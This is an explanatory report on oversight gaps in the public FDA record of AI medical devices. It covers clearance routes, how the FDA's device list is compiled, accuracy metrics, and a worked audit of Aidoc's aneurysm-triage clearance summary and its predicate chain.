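# Oversight gaps in the public FDA record of AI medical devices

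## How AI medical devices reach the US market and what the FDA publishes

An AI medical device is software or hardware that uses artificial intelligence or machine learning for a medical purpose. Some look for tumors on scans or detect abnormal heart rhythms in hospitals. Others are worn on a patient's wrist or run on a phone. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, call these devices a routine part of clinical practice. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which of them companies may sell. It publishes a list of AI devices it has authorized, a summary of the evidence behind most of them and, once a device is in use, reports of malfunctions, injuries and recalls.

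Hospitals, researchers and journalists rely heavily on the FDA's public records to find out how well a company tested its device and whether anyone is monitoring it now. Each record exists because of a particular rule or practice, and many of the gaps come from what the rules don't require.

### Devices, risk classes and routes to market

The FDA has authority over a software function only if it meets the definition of "device" in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which depends largely on whether the maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for Congress, separates software that is a device by itself, such as a program that reads scans from any hospital's scanner, from software that is part of a physical device, such as the program inside the scanner. In 2016, Congress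 narrowed the definition to exclude software for hospital administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data, as well as some software that advises clinicians. Much of the AI in health care therefore never appears in the FDA's device records.

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). Makers of devices in every class must follow general controls, which include registering with the FDA, following its quality rules and reporting certain adverse events. The FDA also sets special controls for many types of class II device. These are binding requirements, such as a particular test or warning label. Most AI devices so far are class II.

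A company with a class II device normally takes the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Act. The company notifies the FDA before sale and argues that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on the market. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. If there is no predicate and the risk is low or moderate, the company can file a De Novo request instead. Granting the request authorizes the device and creates a new device type with its own three-letter product code. Later companies can claim equivalence to that type. Premarket approval (PMA) is the strictest route and is normally for class III devices. The company must show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective.

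To be substantially equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology must be the same or differ only in ways that do not "raise different questions of safety and effectiveness" (FDA wording, quoted in *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, a 2026 guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs). Performance testing then has to support the comparison. For a program that reads scans, this might mean running it on a few hundred stored images to check that it is about as accurate as the predicate.

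That comparison does not require a company to show that patients fare better. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that clearance does not require testing on people before sale either. The predicate may itself have had little clinical testing, so a chain of comparisons can rest on weak evidence. FDA rules do not bar a company from using a voluntarily recalled device as its predicate, according to Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

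A device may still have been clinically tested even if the FDA did not require it. Windecker and colleagues reviewed the public information on 903 AI devices and found a clinical performance study for 505, an explicit statement that there had been none for 218, and no mention either way for the remaining 180. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not treat heavy use of the 510(k) route as a sign of weak oversight in itself, because it is the ordinary route for moderate-risk devices of every kind.

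### The public records of one device

In 2018 the FDA granted De Novo request DEN170073, for software that examines CT angiograms (X-ray scans of the blood vessels) and notifies a stroke team when it suspects a blockage in a large vessel. The grant created product code QAS. By mid-2026 the FDA had cleared 85 more submissions under that code, from 27 groups of manufacturers.

The manufacturer sends the FDA a 510(k) submission. When the FDA clears the device, it adds an entry to its public 510(k) database and attaches the clearance summary, a PDF that typically describes the intended use, the predicate and the testing in outline. In a later update, the agency adds a row for the device to its AI-enabled device list. The row has six fields: date of decision, submission number, device name, company, lead review panel (the medical specialty under which the FDA handled the review) and product code.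 It does not include an accuracy figure or describe the algorithm. The submission number is the useful field for an auditor because it links to the database entry, which contains the summary. Its prefix also shows the review route: K for 510(k), DEN for De Novo and P for PMA.

If the company later makes a significant change to the program, it generally needs a new clearance, unless the FDA has already authorized a plan that covers the change. Each new clearance gets its own number, summary and row in the list, often under almost the same product name.

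If the program misses a blocked vessel and may have contributed to serious harm to the patient, the manufacturer must tell the FDA. The FDA publishes a report in MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), its database of adverse events for all kinds of devices. If the company corrects the program or takes it off the market, the FDA also adds an entry to its recall database, with a recall number and the company's stated reason. Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order from device classes, so a class I recall is the most serious kind, while a class I device carries the least risk.

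No one publishes these records already linked, so researchers link them themselves, using different methods. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, used submission numbers to link the list to summaries, MAUDE and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE by manufacturer and device name. Totals also depend on the counting rules, because one recall can cover several devices and one device can have several recalls. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, which gave 182 recall events for 60 devices.

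In most cases, a company's full submission to the FDA, the largest document in the process, never becomes public. On the page that carries its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency notes that the public summaries leave out most of what a company may submit. They omit proprietary material, which the FDA redacts even when it releases a file. Kavishwar and Lotter (2026), in *FDA AI Search*, collected the documents for all 1,247 devices on the list in July 2025 and found the full submission, in redacted form, for about 1% of them, after requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA also rarely publishes its reasoning. Ren and colleagues record a decision summary, which sets out the agency's rationale, for only 46 of 903 devices.

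Anyone can check whether the summary reports a prospective study, but usually not whether the company did one, because a study missing from the summary might still be in the file. An auditor should therefore keep the two claims separate.

### How the FDA compiles the list, and what is on it

FDA staff compile the AI list themselves, without applications from companies. They identify devices mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms from an agency glossary. The search can miss a device whose summary lacks those terms, which is one reason the FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive and encourages companies to include suitable information in their summaries. If a device's summary was not yet public when staff gathered the data, the agency holds the device for a later update.

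The method has changed. In June 2022, the page, then titled *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices*, described a search that also included materials published by manufacturers, which the current description does not mention. The FDA also updates the list irregularly. Lenz (2025), in *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, noted that the agency did not update the list from September 2024 until July 2025.

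The FDA adds some devices to its list late, so counts for past periods change. On 19 October 2023 the list held 691 devices. By IntuitionLabs' count, the September 2026 version has 807 decisions dated on or before that day, so the earlier list lacked about one in seven of the devices now listed for that period. In at least one case the later count is lower. Trade press reported 1,451 devices at the end of 2025, but the September 2026 version has 1,433 decisions up to that date. Recent growth figures are best read as provisional.

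Alshahrani copied the full table on 15 October 2026 from the FDA's page, which had last been updated on 4 September. The table had 1,614 entries, with decisions dated from September 1995 to 29 June 2026. IntuitionLabs counted the same total in that update. The Congressional Research Service's figure of about 1,450, from June 2026, reflects an older count.

| Lead review panel | Entries | Share of list | 510(k) | De Novo | PMA |
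|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Radiology | 1,230 | 76.2% | 1,212 | 9 | 9 |
| Cardiovascular | 154 | 9.5% | 144 | 6 | 4 |
| Neurology | 73 | 4.5% | 69 | 4 | 0 |
| All others | 157 | 9.7% | 128 | 21 | 8 |
| Whole list | 1,614 | 100% | 1,553 (96.2%) | 40 (2.5%) | 21 (1.3%) |

*Entries on the FDA's list as of its September 2026 update, from Alshahrani's data.*

The FDA authorized 18 AI devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Three in five entries on its list date from 2023 or later, so an analysis that stopped in 2022 covers a minority of today's list. Radiology's share peaked at 85.7% in 2020–2022 and has since fallen, although the number of radiology devices keeps rising. Only 1.5% of radiology entries came through De Novo or PMA, compared with 11.2% of other entries. Alshahrani suggests this is because radiology acquired AI devices early, which gave later applicants plenty of predicates to choose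 from. That is plausible, but it can't be tested from the list alone because the list doesn't record a device's risk class.

De Novo grants have only a 2.5% share, but they shape the evidence that the FDA expects from later devices through the special controls that come with each new product code. The grants created 40 product codes, 22 of which have since been used for a total of 181 clearances.

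Each entry is one authorization, and a product can have several. The company Aidoc has 35 entries for six product names, mostly successive clearances of its triage software for different findings. Alshahrani merged such versions by manufacturer and name and counted 1,195 devices. The count is approximate because names don't reliably show which entries are the same device.

The entries also include both programs that only interpret images and CT, magnetic resonance or ultrasound machines that use AI to reduce noise, reconstruct the picture or help position the patient. These machines may give no diagnostic output. Alshahrani found 399 entries (24.7%) under product codes for imaging equipment, although a few of those are software accessories. Windecker and colleagues divided their 903 devices by physical form and found that 664 (73.5%) were software alone and 239 (26.5%) combined software with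 hardware. The imaging and hardware shares are similar, but they cover different sets of devices, since a heart monitor with AI is hardware but not imaging equipment.

This mixture can badly distort a statistic. In the sample that Ren and colleagues used, companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices with hardware and 2.1% of the standalone software. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a cracking probe handle and low battery life, which count as recalls of AI devices even though neither problem has any evident connection with an algorithm.

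The list has no field for the type of AI either. The FDA plans to explore ways to tag devices that use foundation models, which are large, broadly trained models such as the language models behind chatbots. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no authorized device with generative AI.

### Why studies of "all" AI devices have different totals

Researchers trying to study every AI device have started from totals as far apart as 691 and 1,614, mostly because they counted at different times. Some of the remaining difference comes from which regulatory routes they included and how they handled duplicates. Babic, Cohen and colleagues restricted their final dataset to 510(k)-cleared devices from 2010 onward in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025). Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues combined the FDA's list with a catalogue from the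 American College of Radiology and removed duplicates in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026).

| Study | Total | Cut-off | What the total includes |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 27 July 2023 | Listed devices, all three routes |
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | End of 2023 | 510(k)-cleared devices from 2010 on |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 31 August 2024 | Listed devices, all routes, and two exempt from 510(k) |
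| Lee and colleagues | 950 | List as of November 2024 | Listed devices |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | 5 December 2025 | FDA list plus radiology catalogue, without duplicates |
| Alshahrani | 1,614 | 29 June 2026 | Every list entry, repeat versions included |

Several of these totals need closer examination. Babic and colleagues write of "approximately 950" devices in their abstract, but their results are based on 823, at a time when the FDA counted 882. The FDA's list had 950 devices in early August 2024, yet Windecker and colleagues, who report no selection criteria, had 903 at the end of that month. The gap probably comes from when and how each team copied the list. The total of 1,357 "without duplicates" very likely still includes successive versions of one product as separate devices, since it is well above Alshahrani's 1,195 merged devices even though its data end half a year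 earlier.

A paper's publication date is a poor guide to the age of its data. Ren and colleagues published in June 2026 but reused the 903 devices from August 2024. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, by Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, gives a total of 1,016 devices "as of May 2025" in its abstract and "as of December 2024" in its results. The FDA did not update the list between those months, so both dates may correctly describe the same download, but the total cannot include devices that the agency authorized in early 2025.

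Lin and colleagues found recalls for 5.8% of the devices they studied, and Windecker and colleagues found recalls for 4.8% of a later sample. The lower rate doesn't show that newer devices are safer, because some devices in the later sample had been on the market for only weeks. Lin and colleagues looked up recalls in November 2024 for devices that the FDA had authorized by July 2023, which left at least 15 months for problems to emerge with each device.

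Papers also misuse regulatory terms. Lin and colleagues describe all 691 devices in their study as class II, although three came through PMA, which is normally the route for class III. Many papers call devices "FDA-approved" when the FDA cleared them.

### Sensitivity, specificity and area under the curve

When a clearance summary does report accuracy, it usually uses one of three measures. In a hypothetical test, the stroke program analyzes 1,000 stored scans, 100 of which show a blocked vessel according to expert readers.

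| | Blocked vessel | No blocked vessel |
|---|---:|---:|
| Program raises an alert | 90 | 180 |
| Program raises no alert | 10 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of scans with the condition that the program flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of scans without the condition that it does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Neither figure is the chance that an alert is correct. The program raises 270 alerts, of which 90, or one in three, are correct. That share would be lower in a hospital where blocked vessels are rarer.

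Most such programs first compute a score for each scan and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more blocked vessels and causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible threshold, and the table above supplies just one point on it. The area under the curve (AUC) sums up the whole curve in one number, which has a simple meaning:

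AUC = P(score of a random scan with the condition > score of a random scan without it),

with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

The AUC covers all thresholds, so it does not depend on the one the company chose. If the company raises the threshold until the program flags only 40 of the 100 blocked vessels and 9 of the 900 other scans, sensitivity falls to 40% and specificity rises to 99%, but the AUC does not change. Windecker and colleagues found real devices with a high AUC and very low sensitivity or specificity. To judge a device that a stroke team will depend on, a reader also needs the threshold and the sensitivity at that threshold.

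Many summaries give none of these figures. Lin and colleagues found a sensitivity in 24.0% of summaries. Windecker and colleagues reported 36.2%, but only among the 505 devices with a clinical performance study. Out of all 903 devices, the share is 20.3%, so the higher percentage is not evidence that disclosure improved. Counting all devices somewhat understates disclosure, because some software, such as software that only removes noise from a scan, has no sensitivity to report. A fairer denominator would be the devices that detect or classify something.

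## Reading a clearance summary and tracing its predicates

To find out how a company tested a particular device, an auditor has to rely mainly on the clearance summary, which the company writes and the FDA publishes with the clearance letter. A federal regulation sets the summary's minimum contents. It does not require several facts that matter for AI, so it helps to know the regulation before criticizing a company for an omission.

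### What a company must include

Section 807.92 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Content and format of a 510(k) summary* (eCFR), requires a summary to give enough detail for a reader to understand the basis for substantial equivalence. The company must identify the predicate, describe the device and how it works, state its intended use and compare its technology with the predicate's. If the new device is for different conditions or patients than the predicate, the company must explain why the difference does not affect safety or effectiveness.

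When the FDA's decision also depends on performance data, the company has to add a "brief discussion" of its nonclinical and clinical tests and state the conclusions it drew from them. For clinical tests, it must also describe the subjects and the results where applicable.

The rule's text has not changed since 1994. It does not mention training data, the number of hospitals, results by subgroup or targets set before the test. It does include a catch-all for other clinical test information relevant to the decision, and the FDA can ask for more, but a company that leaves these items out has not clearly broken the rule.

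Sections of the full submission behind the summary range from one page to 50 or more, according to the FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*. Some devices have no summary because the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) lets a company file a "510(k) statement" instead, which is a promise to supply safety and effectiveness information on request. An auditor can write to the company for that information.

### Filling in an extraction form

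The best starting point is the device's entry in the 510(k) database. The entry for K214043, for example, shows the product code, the dates, the submission type, a link to the summary and whether the FDA authorized a predetermined change control plan (a plan for later changes to the software). Readers can use the regulation number in the entry to find the special controls for that type of device.

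The auditor then reads the whole summary and records, with page numbers:

- the intended use and the intended user
- the inputs the device needs and the outputs it gives
- the training data: how many cases, from where, and whether the same hospitals also supplied test cases
- the test data and the number of sites
- the reference standard, meaning the answers against which the company scored the device (FDA documents call it "ground truth"), including who decided them and how they settled disagreements
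- subgroups, keeping the make-up of the test set apart from the device's accuracy in each group
- the results, and any targets the company set in advance
- the predicate

Each field gets one of three marks. "Reported" means the summary has enough detail to check the statement or compare it with another device. "Vague" means the company mentions the subject but leaves out that detail. "Silent" means the summary doesn't mention the subject.

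Readers can also compare the intended use with the company's advertising. In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) compared 119 summaries with marketing materials and judged 12.6% of the devices discrepant because companies advertised AI capabilities that the summaries did not support.

### A worked example: software that flags brain aneurysms

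On 27 January 2026 the FDA cleared a version of BriefCase-Triage, made by the Israeli company Aidoc, that checks CT scans for brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst. The program alerts a specialist to suspected cases so that someone reads those scans sooner. It does not diagnose, and radiologists still read every scan. The form below draws on the summary that the FDA (2026) published under number K251195.

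| Field | Entry | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Flag suspected aneurysms of 3.0 mm or larger in patients aged 18 and over | Reported |
| User | "Appropriately trained medical specialists"; no specialty or training given | Vague |
| Inputs and outputs | Contrast CT scans that include the brain; a pop-up alert and an unmarked preview image | Reported |
| Training data | Manually labeled scans; no number, source or patient description | Vague |
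| Test data | 544 existing scans, 246 with an aneurysm | Reported |
| Sites | Six in the US, not named | Reported |
| Reference standard | Three senior board-certified radiologists; no rule for disagreements | Reported |
| Make-up of the test set | Age, sex, scanner maker, slice thickness, type of scan | Reported |
| Race or ethnicity | Nothing | Silent |
| Accuracy by subgroup | Nothing | Silent |
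| Targets | 80% for both sensitivity and specificity | Reported |
| Results | Sensitivity 87.8% (95% confidence interval 83.1–91.6); specificity 91.6% (87.9–94.5) | Reported |
| Chance that an alert is correct | 47.6%, with no statement of how common aneurysms were assumed to be | Vague |
| Time saved against usual care | Nothing; the company compares alert times with the predicate's | Silent |
| Predicate | BriefCase for brain aneurysm, K213721 | Reported |

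This summary is fairly informative, but simple arithmetic reveals problems that the marks don't show. The percentages mean that the program flagged 216 of 246 aneurysm scans and correctly left 273 of 298 other scans unflagged. It missed 30 aneurysm scans and raised 25 false alarms. Of its 241 alerts in the test, 90% were correct, yet Aidoc puts the chance that an alert is correct at 47.6%.

Both figures can be right. Almost half of the test scans showed an aneurysm, which is far more than a hospital would see, so the company evidently recalculated the figure for a lower prevalence. An auditor can recover that prevalence, *p*, from the rule

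PPV / (1 − PPV) = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × [*p* / (1 − *p*)],

where PPV, the positive predictive value, is the chance that an alert is correct. The left side is 0.476 / 0.524, or about 0.91. The first bracket is about 10.5. That makes *p* / (1 − *p*) about 0.087 and *p* about 8%. Aidoc does not state this number or justify it in the summary. In a hospital where 3% of scans showed an aneurysm, the same accuracy would make only about one alert in four correct.

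The timing data are mislabeled. Aidoc describes the average alert time of 44.8 seconds as covering all true positives, but it gives the number of cases as 241, and there were only 216 true positives. The figure of 241 matches the total number of alerts, including false ones. The mislabeling probably makes little difference to the average, but it would mislead anyone who used 241 to calculate the sensitivity.

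The summary also does not show whether the program was trained on scans from the test hospitals. Aidoc states that the test cases were "distinct in time or center" from the training cases. Because of the "or", the same hospital could have supplied both sets of cases, as long as the scans came from different periods.

Finally, a summary can contain plain errors. In the conclusions, Aidoc describes both aneurysm devices as intended for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The wording probably came from the summary of another Aidoc product. The company also refers to four additional alert thresholds after listing three. FDA clearance evidently does not guarantee that a summary is free of such errors, so an auditor should check the closing statements against the data.

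Other companies disclose different information under the same regulation. The FDA (2026) cleared Annalise Enterprise, which flags signs of stroke on brain CT scans, five weeks later under the same product code. In the clearance summary, its maker, Harrison.ai, states that the training set contained more than 200,000 scans and that the predicate has had no design-related recall. Aidoc does not say whether its own predicate has had such a recall.

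### Following the predicates back to 2018

To trace a lineage, the auditor opens the summary of the named predicate, finds that device's own predicate, and continues until reaching a device that had none. At each step, the auditor notes what changed in the condition, the type of scan, the method and the evidence.

| Device | Looks for | Scans | Test | Alert time compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
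| BriefCase-Triage, K251195 (2026) | Aneurysms of 3 mm or more | Any contrast CT that includes the brain | 544 scans, 6 sites | Predicate |
| BriefCase, K213721 (2022) | Aneurysms above 5 mm | CT angiograms of the head | 268 scans, 5 sites | Usual care, 65 cases |
| ContaCT, DEN170073 (2018) | Blocked large vessels | CT angiograms of the head and neck | 300 scans, 2 sites | Usual care, 44 cases |

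*A fourth device, BriefCase for bleeding in the brain (K203508), comes between the 2022 and 2018 entries.*

The 2026 device's immediate predicate is Aidoc's 2022 aneurysm device. The consultancy Innolitics republishes the 2022 device's FDA documents as searchable text below an AI-generated digest, but figures should come from the FDA text. Between 2022 and 2026, Aidoc lowered the minimum aneurysm size and widened the range of scans. Aidoc describes the two devices' technology as identical apart from extra thresholds and "minor changes in inclusion and exclusion criteria". One of those changes made the new test harder, because Aidoc no longer excluded scans blurred by movement or metal. Small aneurysms are also harder to see, but the 2026 summary gives no separate sensitivity for those between 3 and 5 mm.

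The evidence on speed also changed. In 2022 Aidoc compared its alerts with usual practice at two US hospitals, using 65 scans in which the program had correctly flagged an aneurysm. The alert took 4.2 minutes on average, while radiologists took 89.4 minutes to open the scan. In 2026 the company compared the new program only with the old one and concluded that clinicians "may have the same benefit". The public evidence that the 2026 device saves time over usual care therefore comes from those 65 scans, which an earlier version flagged while looking for larger aneurysms.

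The next predicate looks for bleeding on CT scans taken without contrast dye. Aidoc called it identical to the 2022 device except for the algorithm's training. The training differed in both the condition and the kind of scan, so test results for one program are weak evidence of the other's accuracy.

The chain of predicates ends with ContaCT, the stroke software whose De Novo grant created product code QAS. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced all 67 triage devices it studied back to ContaCT. According to the FDA's decision summary, ContaCT outlined the large vessels, measured how far the contrast dye filled them and sent an alert if the length fell below 60 mm. BriefCase instead uses deep learning, in which a neural network learns from labeled images what to look for.

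The decision summary is more informative than either aneurysm summary because it includes the FDA's reasoning. Only 85 of the 300 scans had a record of when a radiologist had notified the specialist, and 44 of those were true positives. For these 44 scans, ContaCT's alert took 7.32 minutes on average, compared with 58.72 minutes in usual care. The agency acknowledged that using only this subset might have biased the comparison but judged the difference too large for bias to explain. But it redacted the accuracy targets, so the public cannot check whether the 80% target used in 2022 and 2026 matches the original.

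The FDA cited stroke research to show that speed helps patients. This included an estimate that each minute saved before treatment adds an average of 4.2 days of healthy life. That research doesn't apply to aneurysms, and Aidoc cites nothing comparable in its two aneurysm summaries.

The FDA could still treat all these programs as equivalent because it defined the device type by function. The definition covers software for any disease, as long as it helps prioritize "time sensitive" images and works alongside usual care. The FDA reasoned that if such a program misses a case, a radiologist will still read the scan, so the patient is no worse off than without the program.

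### What studies of predicate networks found

Aidoc's chain stays within one type of device and, after 2018, one company, but other chains link devices for different parts of the body. Youssef and colleagues mapped the lineages of 98 radiology devices cleared by October 2023. All 25 that help diagnose a condition, including some that also locate it, went back to two De Novo devices, one for breast lesions and one for bone fractures. The fracture detector was the predicate for breast cancer software, which became the predicate for much of the later breast software. A program for coronary artery disease on ultrasound had breast ultrasound software as its predicate, and one for collapsed lungs had a fracture detector.

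Youssef and colleagues count these jumps as mismatches in clinical function, but they report none among triage devices, even though Aidoc's line moves between bleeding and aneurysms. They seem to have classified triage devices by general task and diagnostic devices by disease. An auditor who counts mismatches should use one level of description throughout.

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) examined how often AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 descended from devices without AI. More than a third had a first-generation predicate without AI. In some radiology and hematology lineages, the last predicate with an AI component dated from 2001. The AI's task often changed along radiology chains. The researchers considered this a safety concern, although they found only a few recalls that might have involved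 the AI.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie et al., 2025) repeated the exercise for the 168 devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. Of the 159 that came through the 510(k) route, 155 had an identifiable predicate. These had 141 different primary predicates, of which 91 (64.5%) were AI devices. The median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, and 137 of the 141 had also come through the 510(k) route. A typical new AI device is therefore at least two comparisons away from any device that the FDA assessed without a predicate.

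The remaining 35.5% of predicates is close to the earlier figure of "more than a third", but neither figure measures weak review. Almarie and colleagues counted a predicate as AI only if it was on the FDA's list, which is incomplete, so some of the "non-AI" predicates may contain AI. Many others are probably unremarkable, since the natural predicate for a CT scanner with AI noise reduction is an older CT scanner. The comparison is more doubtful when a program that interprets images cites a predicate that only displays them. The study also traced only one generation of predicates, so it can't show how far a device has moved from the first device in its line.

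### How weak evidence can pass down a chain

If the FDA accepted each new device with a sensitivity up to three percentage points below its predicate's, sensitivity could fall by 15 points after five clearances without any single comparison looking unreasonable. A fixed target prevents this. Aidoc used a target of 80% in both 2022 and 2026, and the lower end of each confidence interval was above it.

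Even with fixed accuracy targets and accurate summaries, other evidence can become weaker as later products rely on it. If a company shows that its first product saves time, and then that its second is as fast as the first, the evidence that either saves time is the original measurement. That measurement may no longer apply if the second product is designed to detect smaller lesions or if hospitals have since changed how they prioritize scans.

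Comparing technologies adds little protection when both devices are neural networks. Aidoc's comparison table has the same "Algorithm" entry for both aneurysm devices: "Artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images." Two networks can fit that description and make quite different mistakes. In a law article, Kim (2026) argues that substantial equivalence is a poor fit for machine learning altogether, because regulators now apply pathways meant for catheters and leg braces to networks with billions of parameters.

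The main reply to this criticism is that a 510(k) applicant must do more than show that its device resembles the predicate. The FDA's (2020) order classifying ContaCT's device type set special controls that bind every later device of that type. Each company must describe its algorithm and the algorithm's limitations, specify its test protocol in advance, and show with test results that the device provides effective triage. The test set must contain enough cases from important subgroups to estimate the device's performance in each one. Aidoc could not rely on ContaCT's results alone, and it ran new tests.

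So a chain of predicates can't replace testing, at least for device types with detailed controls. But the controls can leave open how good the tests have to be. Those for triage software set no minimum sensitivity or number of hospitals, and they don't require a prospective study. They give faster review as an example of effective triage but don't specify whether the comparison must be with usual care. FDA reviewers decide these points case by case, mostly out of public view.

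The special controls also help an auditor find information missing from the clearance summary. They require the labeling, which includes the user manual, to contain a detailed summary of the performance testing, with results broken down by factors such as lesion characteristics and imaging equipment. Section 807.92 does not require this in the clearance summary. If Aidoc analyzed its results by aneurysm size, the breakdown may well be in the manual, and a hospital considering the product should ask for it.

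### What silence in a summary means

The controls are one reason to think that companies do more testing than their summaries show. Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute give other reasons in a 2025 paper in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish rigor, the quality of the testing, from transparency, how much of it outsiders can see. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, they argue that critics often mistake limited transparency for a lack of rigor.

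Both have worked on FDA-cleared devices, and they describe expectations that the agency has not written down in one place. According to Carey's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, they say the FDA expects test data from several clinical sites that took no part in training, with patients representative of the intended population. They also suspect that nearly all AI devices that take measurements from images were tested on patient data, even where the summary does not mention it. FDA guidance implies that tests on artificial objects may sometimes be enough for such devices.

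This is testimony rather than a count, and it comes from people with inside experience who may also have an interest in the reputation of the process. A proper check would compare full submissions with their summaries, but almost none of those submissions are public. Aidoc's summary uses the wording "time or center", so it neither confirms nor contradicts the claim about separate sites.

Youssef and colleagues found that 56 of 98 summaries did not explain how the company had defined the reference standard. Calculating a sensitivity requires deciding which cases are positive, so if one of these summaries includes a sensitivity, the company must have had a reference standard and left its definition out.

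Lotter told Carey that transparency declines as companies modify a device and file further 510(k)s. When Viz.ai got clearance for a modified ContaCT in 2022, the summary contained so little performance information that the machine-written note from Innolitics refers readers to the original De Novo file. An auditor who scored only the 2022 document would miss the 300-scan study.

This caution does not apply to conclusions about the public record itself, or to those based on what a company states outright, such as that Aidoc's 2026 study was retrospective. Readers can also reliably trace changes of condition along a predicate chain, because the FDA publishes each device's intended use. A hospital that cannot find a program's accuracy for small aneurysms has a problem even if the figure exists in a confidential file.

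Claims that companies did not do something are weaker, because public documents may omit work they did. Windecker and colleagues found 218 devices with an explicit statement that there was no clinical performance study and 180 with no mention of one. Only the explicit statements support a claim that no study took place. Abulibdeh and colleagues put "3 actually tested on patient outcomes" in their title, but acknowledge that a search of public sources may miss studies that manufacturers kept private. They can claim only that they found public evidence of such testing for three devices. Similarly, some of the discrepant devices that Clark and colleagues counted may contain AI that the FDA reviewed but the summary left out.

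Readers can still learn something from what a summary omits, depending on what the company would gain by disclosing it. A successful prospective trial helps to sell a product, so the absence of any mention suggests that there was none. The size of a training set is less useful for sales and can be a trade secret, so readers can infer very little from its absence. Poor results in a subgroup are the hardest to infer from an omission, since a company has good reason to leave them out.

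To make testing more rigorous, Diab and Lotter propose requiring patient data in tests of AI measurement software, studies with human readers for software that uses AI to denoise or reconstruct images, and prospective studies for devices that interpret radiology images on their own. To improve transparency, they recommend a mandatory checklist for 510(k) summaries and a third-party database of device performance. The checklist would let an auditor tell whether a study was not done or just not reported, without requiring companies to run more tests.

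## Judging the validation evidence

When a clearance summary does describe a test, an auditor still has to work out what the test was able to detect. A program that passes every software check can misread scans, and even accurate readings may not improve anyone's care.

### What each kind of study can show

The table ranks the common kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Failures it can miss |
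|---|---|---|
| Bench test | The software runs as specified, or measures a test object correctly | Errors on real patients |
| Accuracy on stored cases | How often the output matches the reference standard | Trouble with scanners, patients or poor images that the test set lacks; doctors ignoring the output or trusting it too much |
| Reader study | Whether doctors read the same cases better with the AI than without it | Effects of real workloads, and habits that form over months |
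| Prospective study in use | How the device performs on patients as they arrive, including crashes and unusable scans | Whether care would have gone just as well without it |
| Randomized trial | What difference the device makes to whatever the researchers measure | Effects they did not measure, or that are too rare for the size of the trial |
| Trial with patient outcomes | Whether patients live longer, avoid serious illness or function better | Very rare or late harms, and changes in later versions |

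The order is only a guide. A retrospective study with cases from 20 hospitals can expose a weakness that a small prospective study at one hospital would miss. A randomized trial may measure only accuracy, so an auditor should record the design and the endpoint separately.

Prospective studies can reveal misuse that no test on stored images would uncover. *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of clinicians who use a decision aid to make the primary diagnosis.

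Transpara, breast-screening software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, has several of these kinds of evidence. For version 1.7.0, the company checked the software's components and then ran the program on 9,122 stored mammography exams, 1,240 of them with cancer, according to the FDA documents that Innolitics republishes. On two-dimensional mammograms, its AUC was 0.949, compared with 0.929 for the predicate, version 1.6.0.

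The summary for 1.7.0 describes no reader study, but the predicate, version 1.6.0, had one. Eighteen radiologists read 240 exams with and without the software, and their average AUC rose from 0.833 to 0.863 with it, according to the predicate's documents on Innolitics. Researchers in Sweden also used version 1.7.0 in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomized trial of more than 100,000 women.

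Reader studies are needed because an accurate program does not necessarily make its users more accurate. Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, cites a review of 106 experiments, not all of them medical, in which people working with AI did slightly worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. People could still have done better with AI than without it, which is the comparison most reader studies make. Fraser recommends testing the AI alone, clinicians alone and clinicians with the AI, and then measuring outcomes where relevant.

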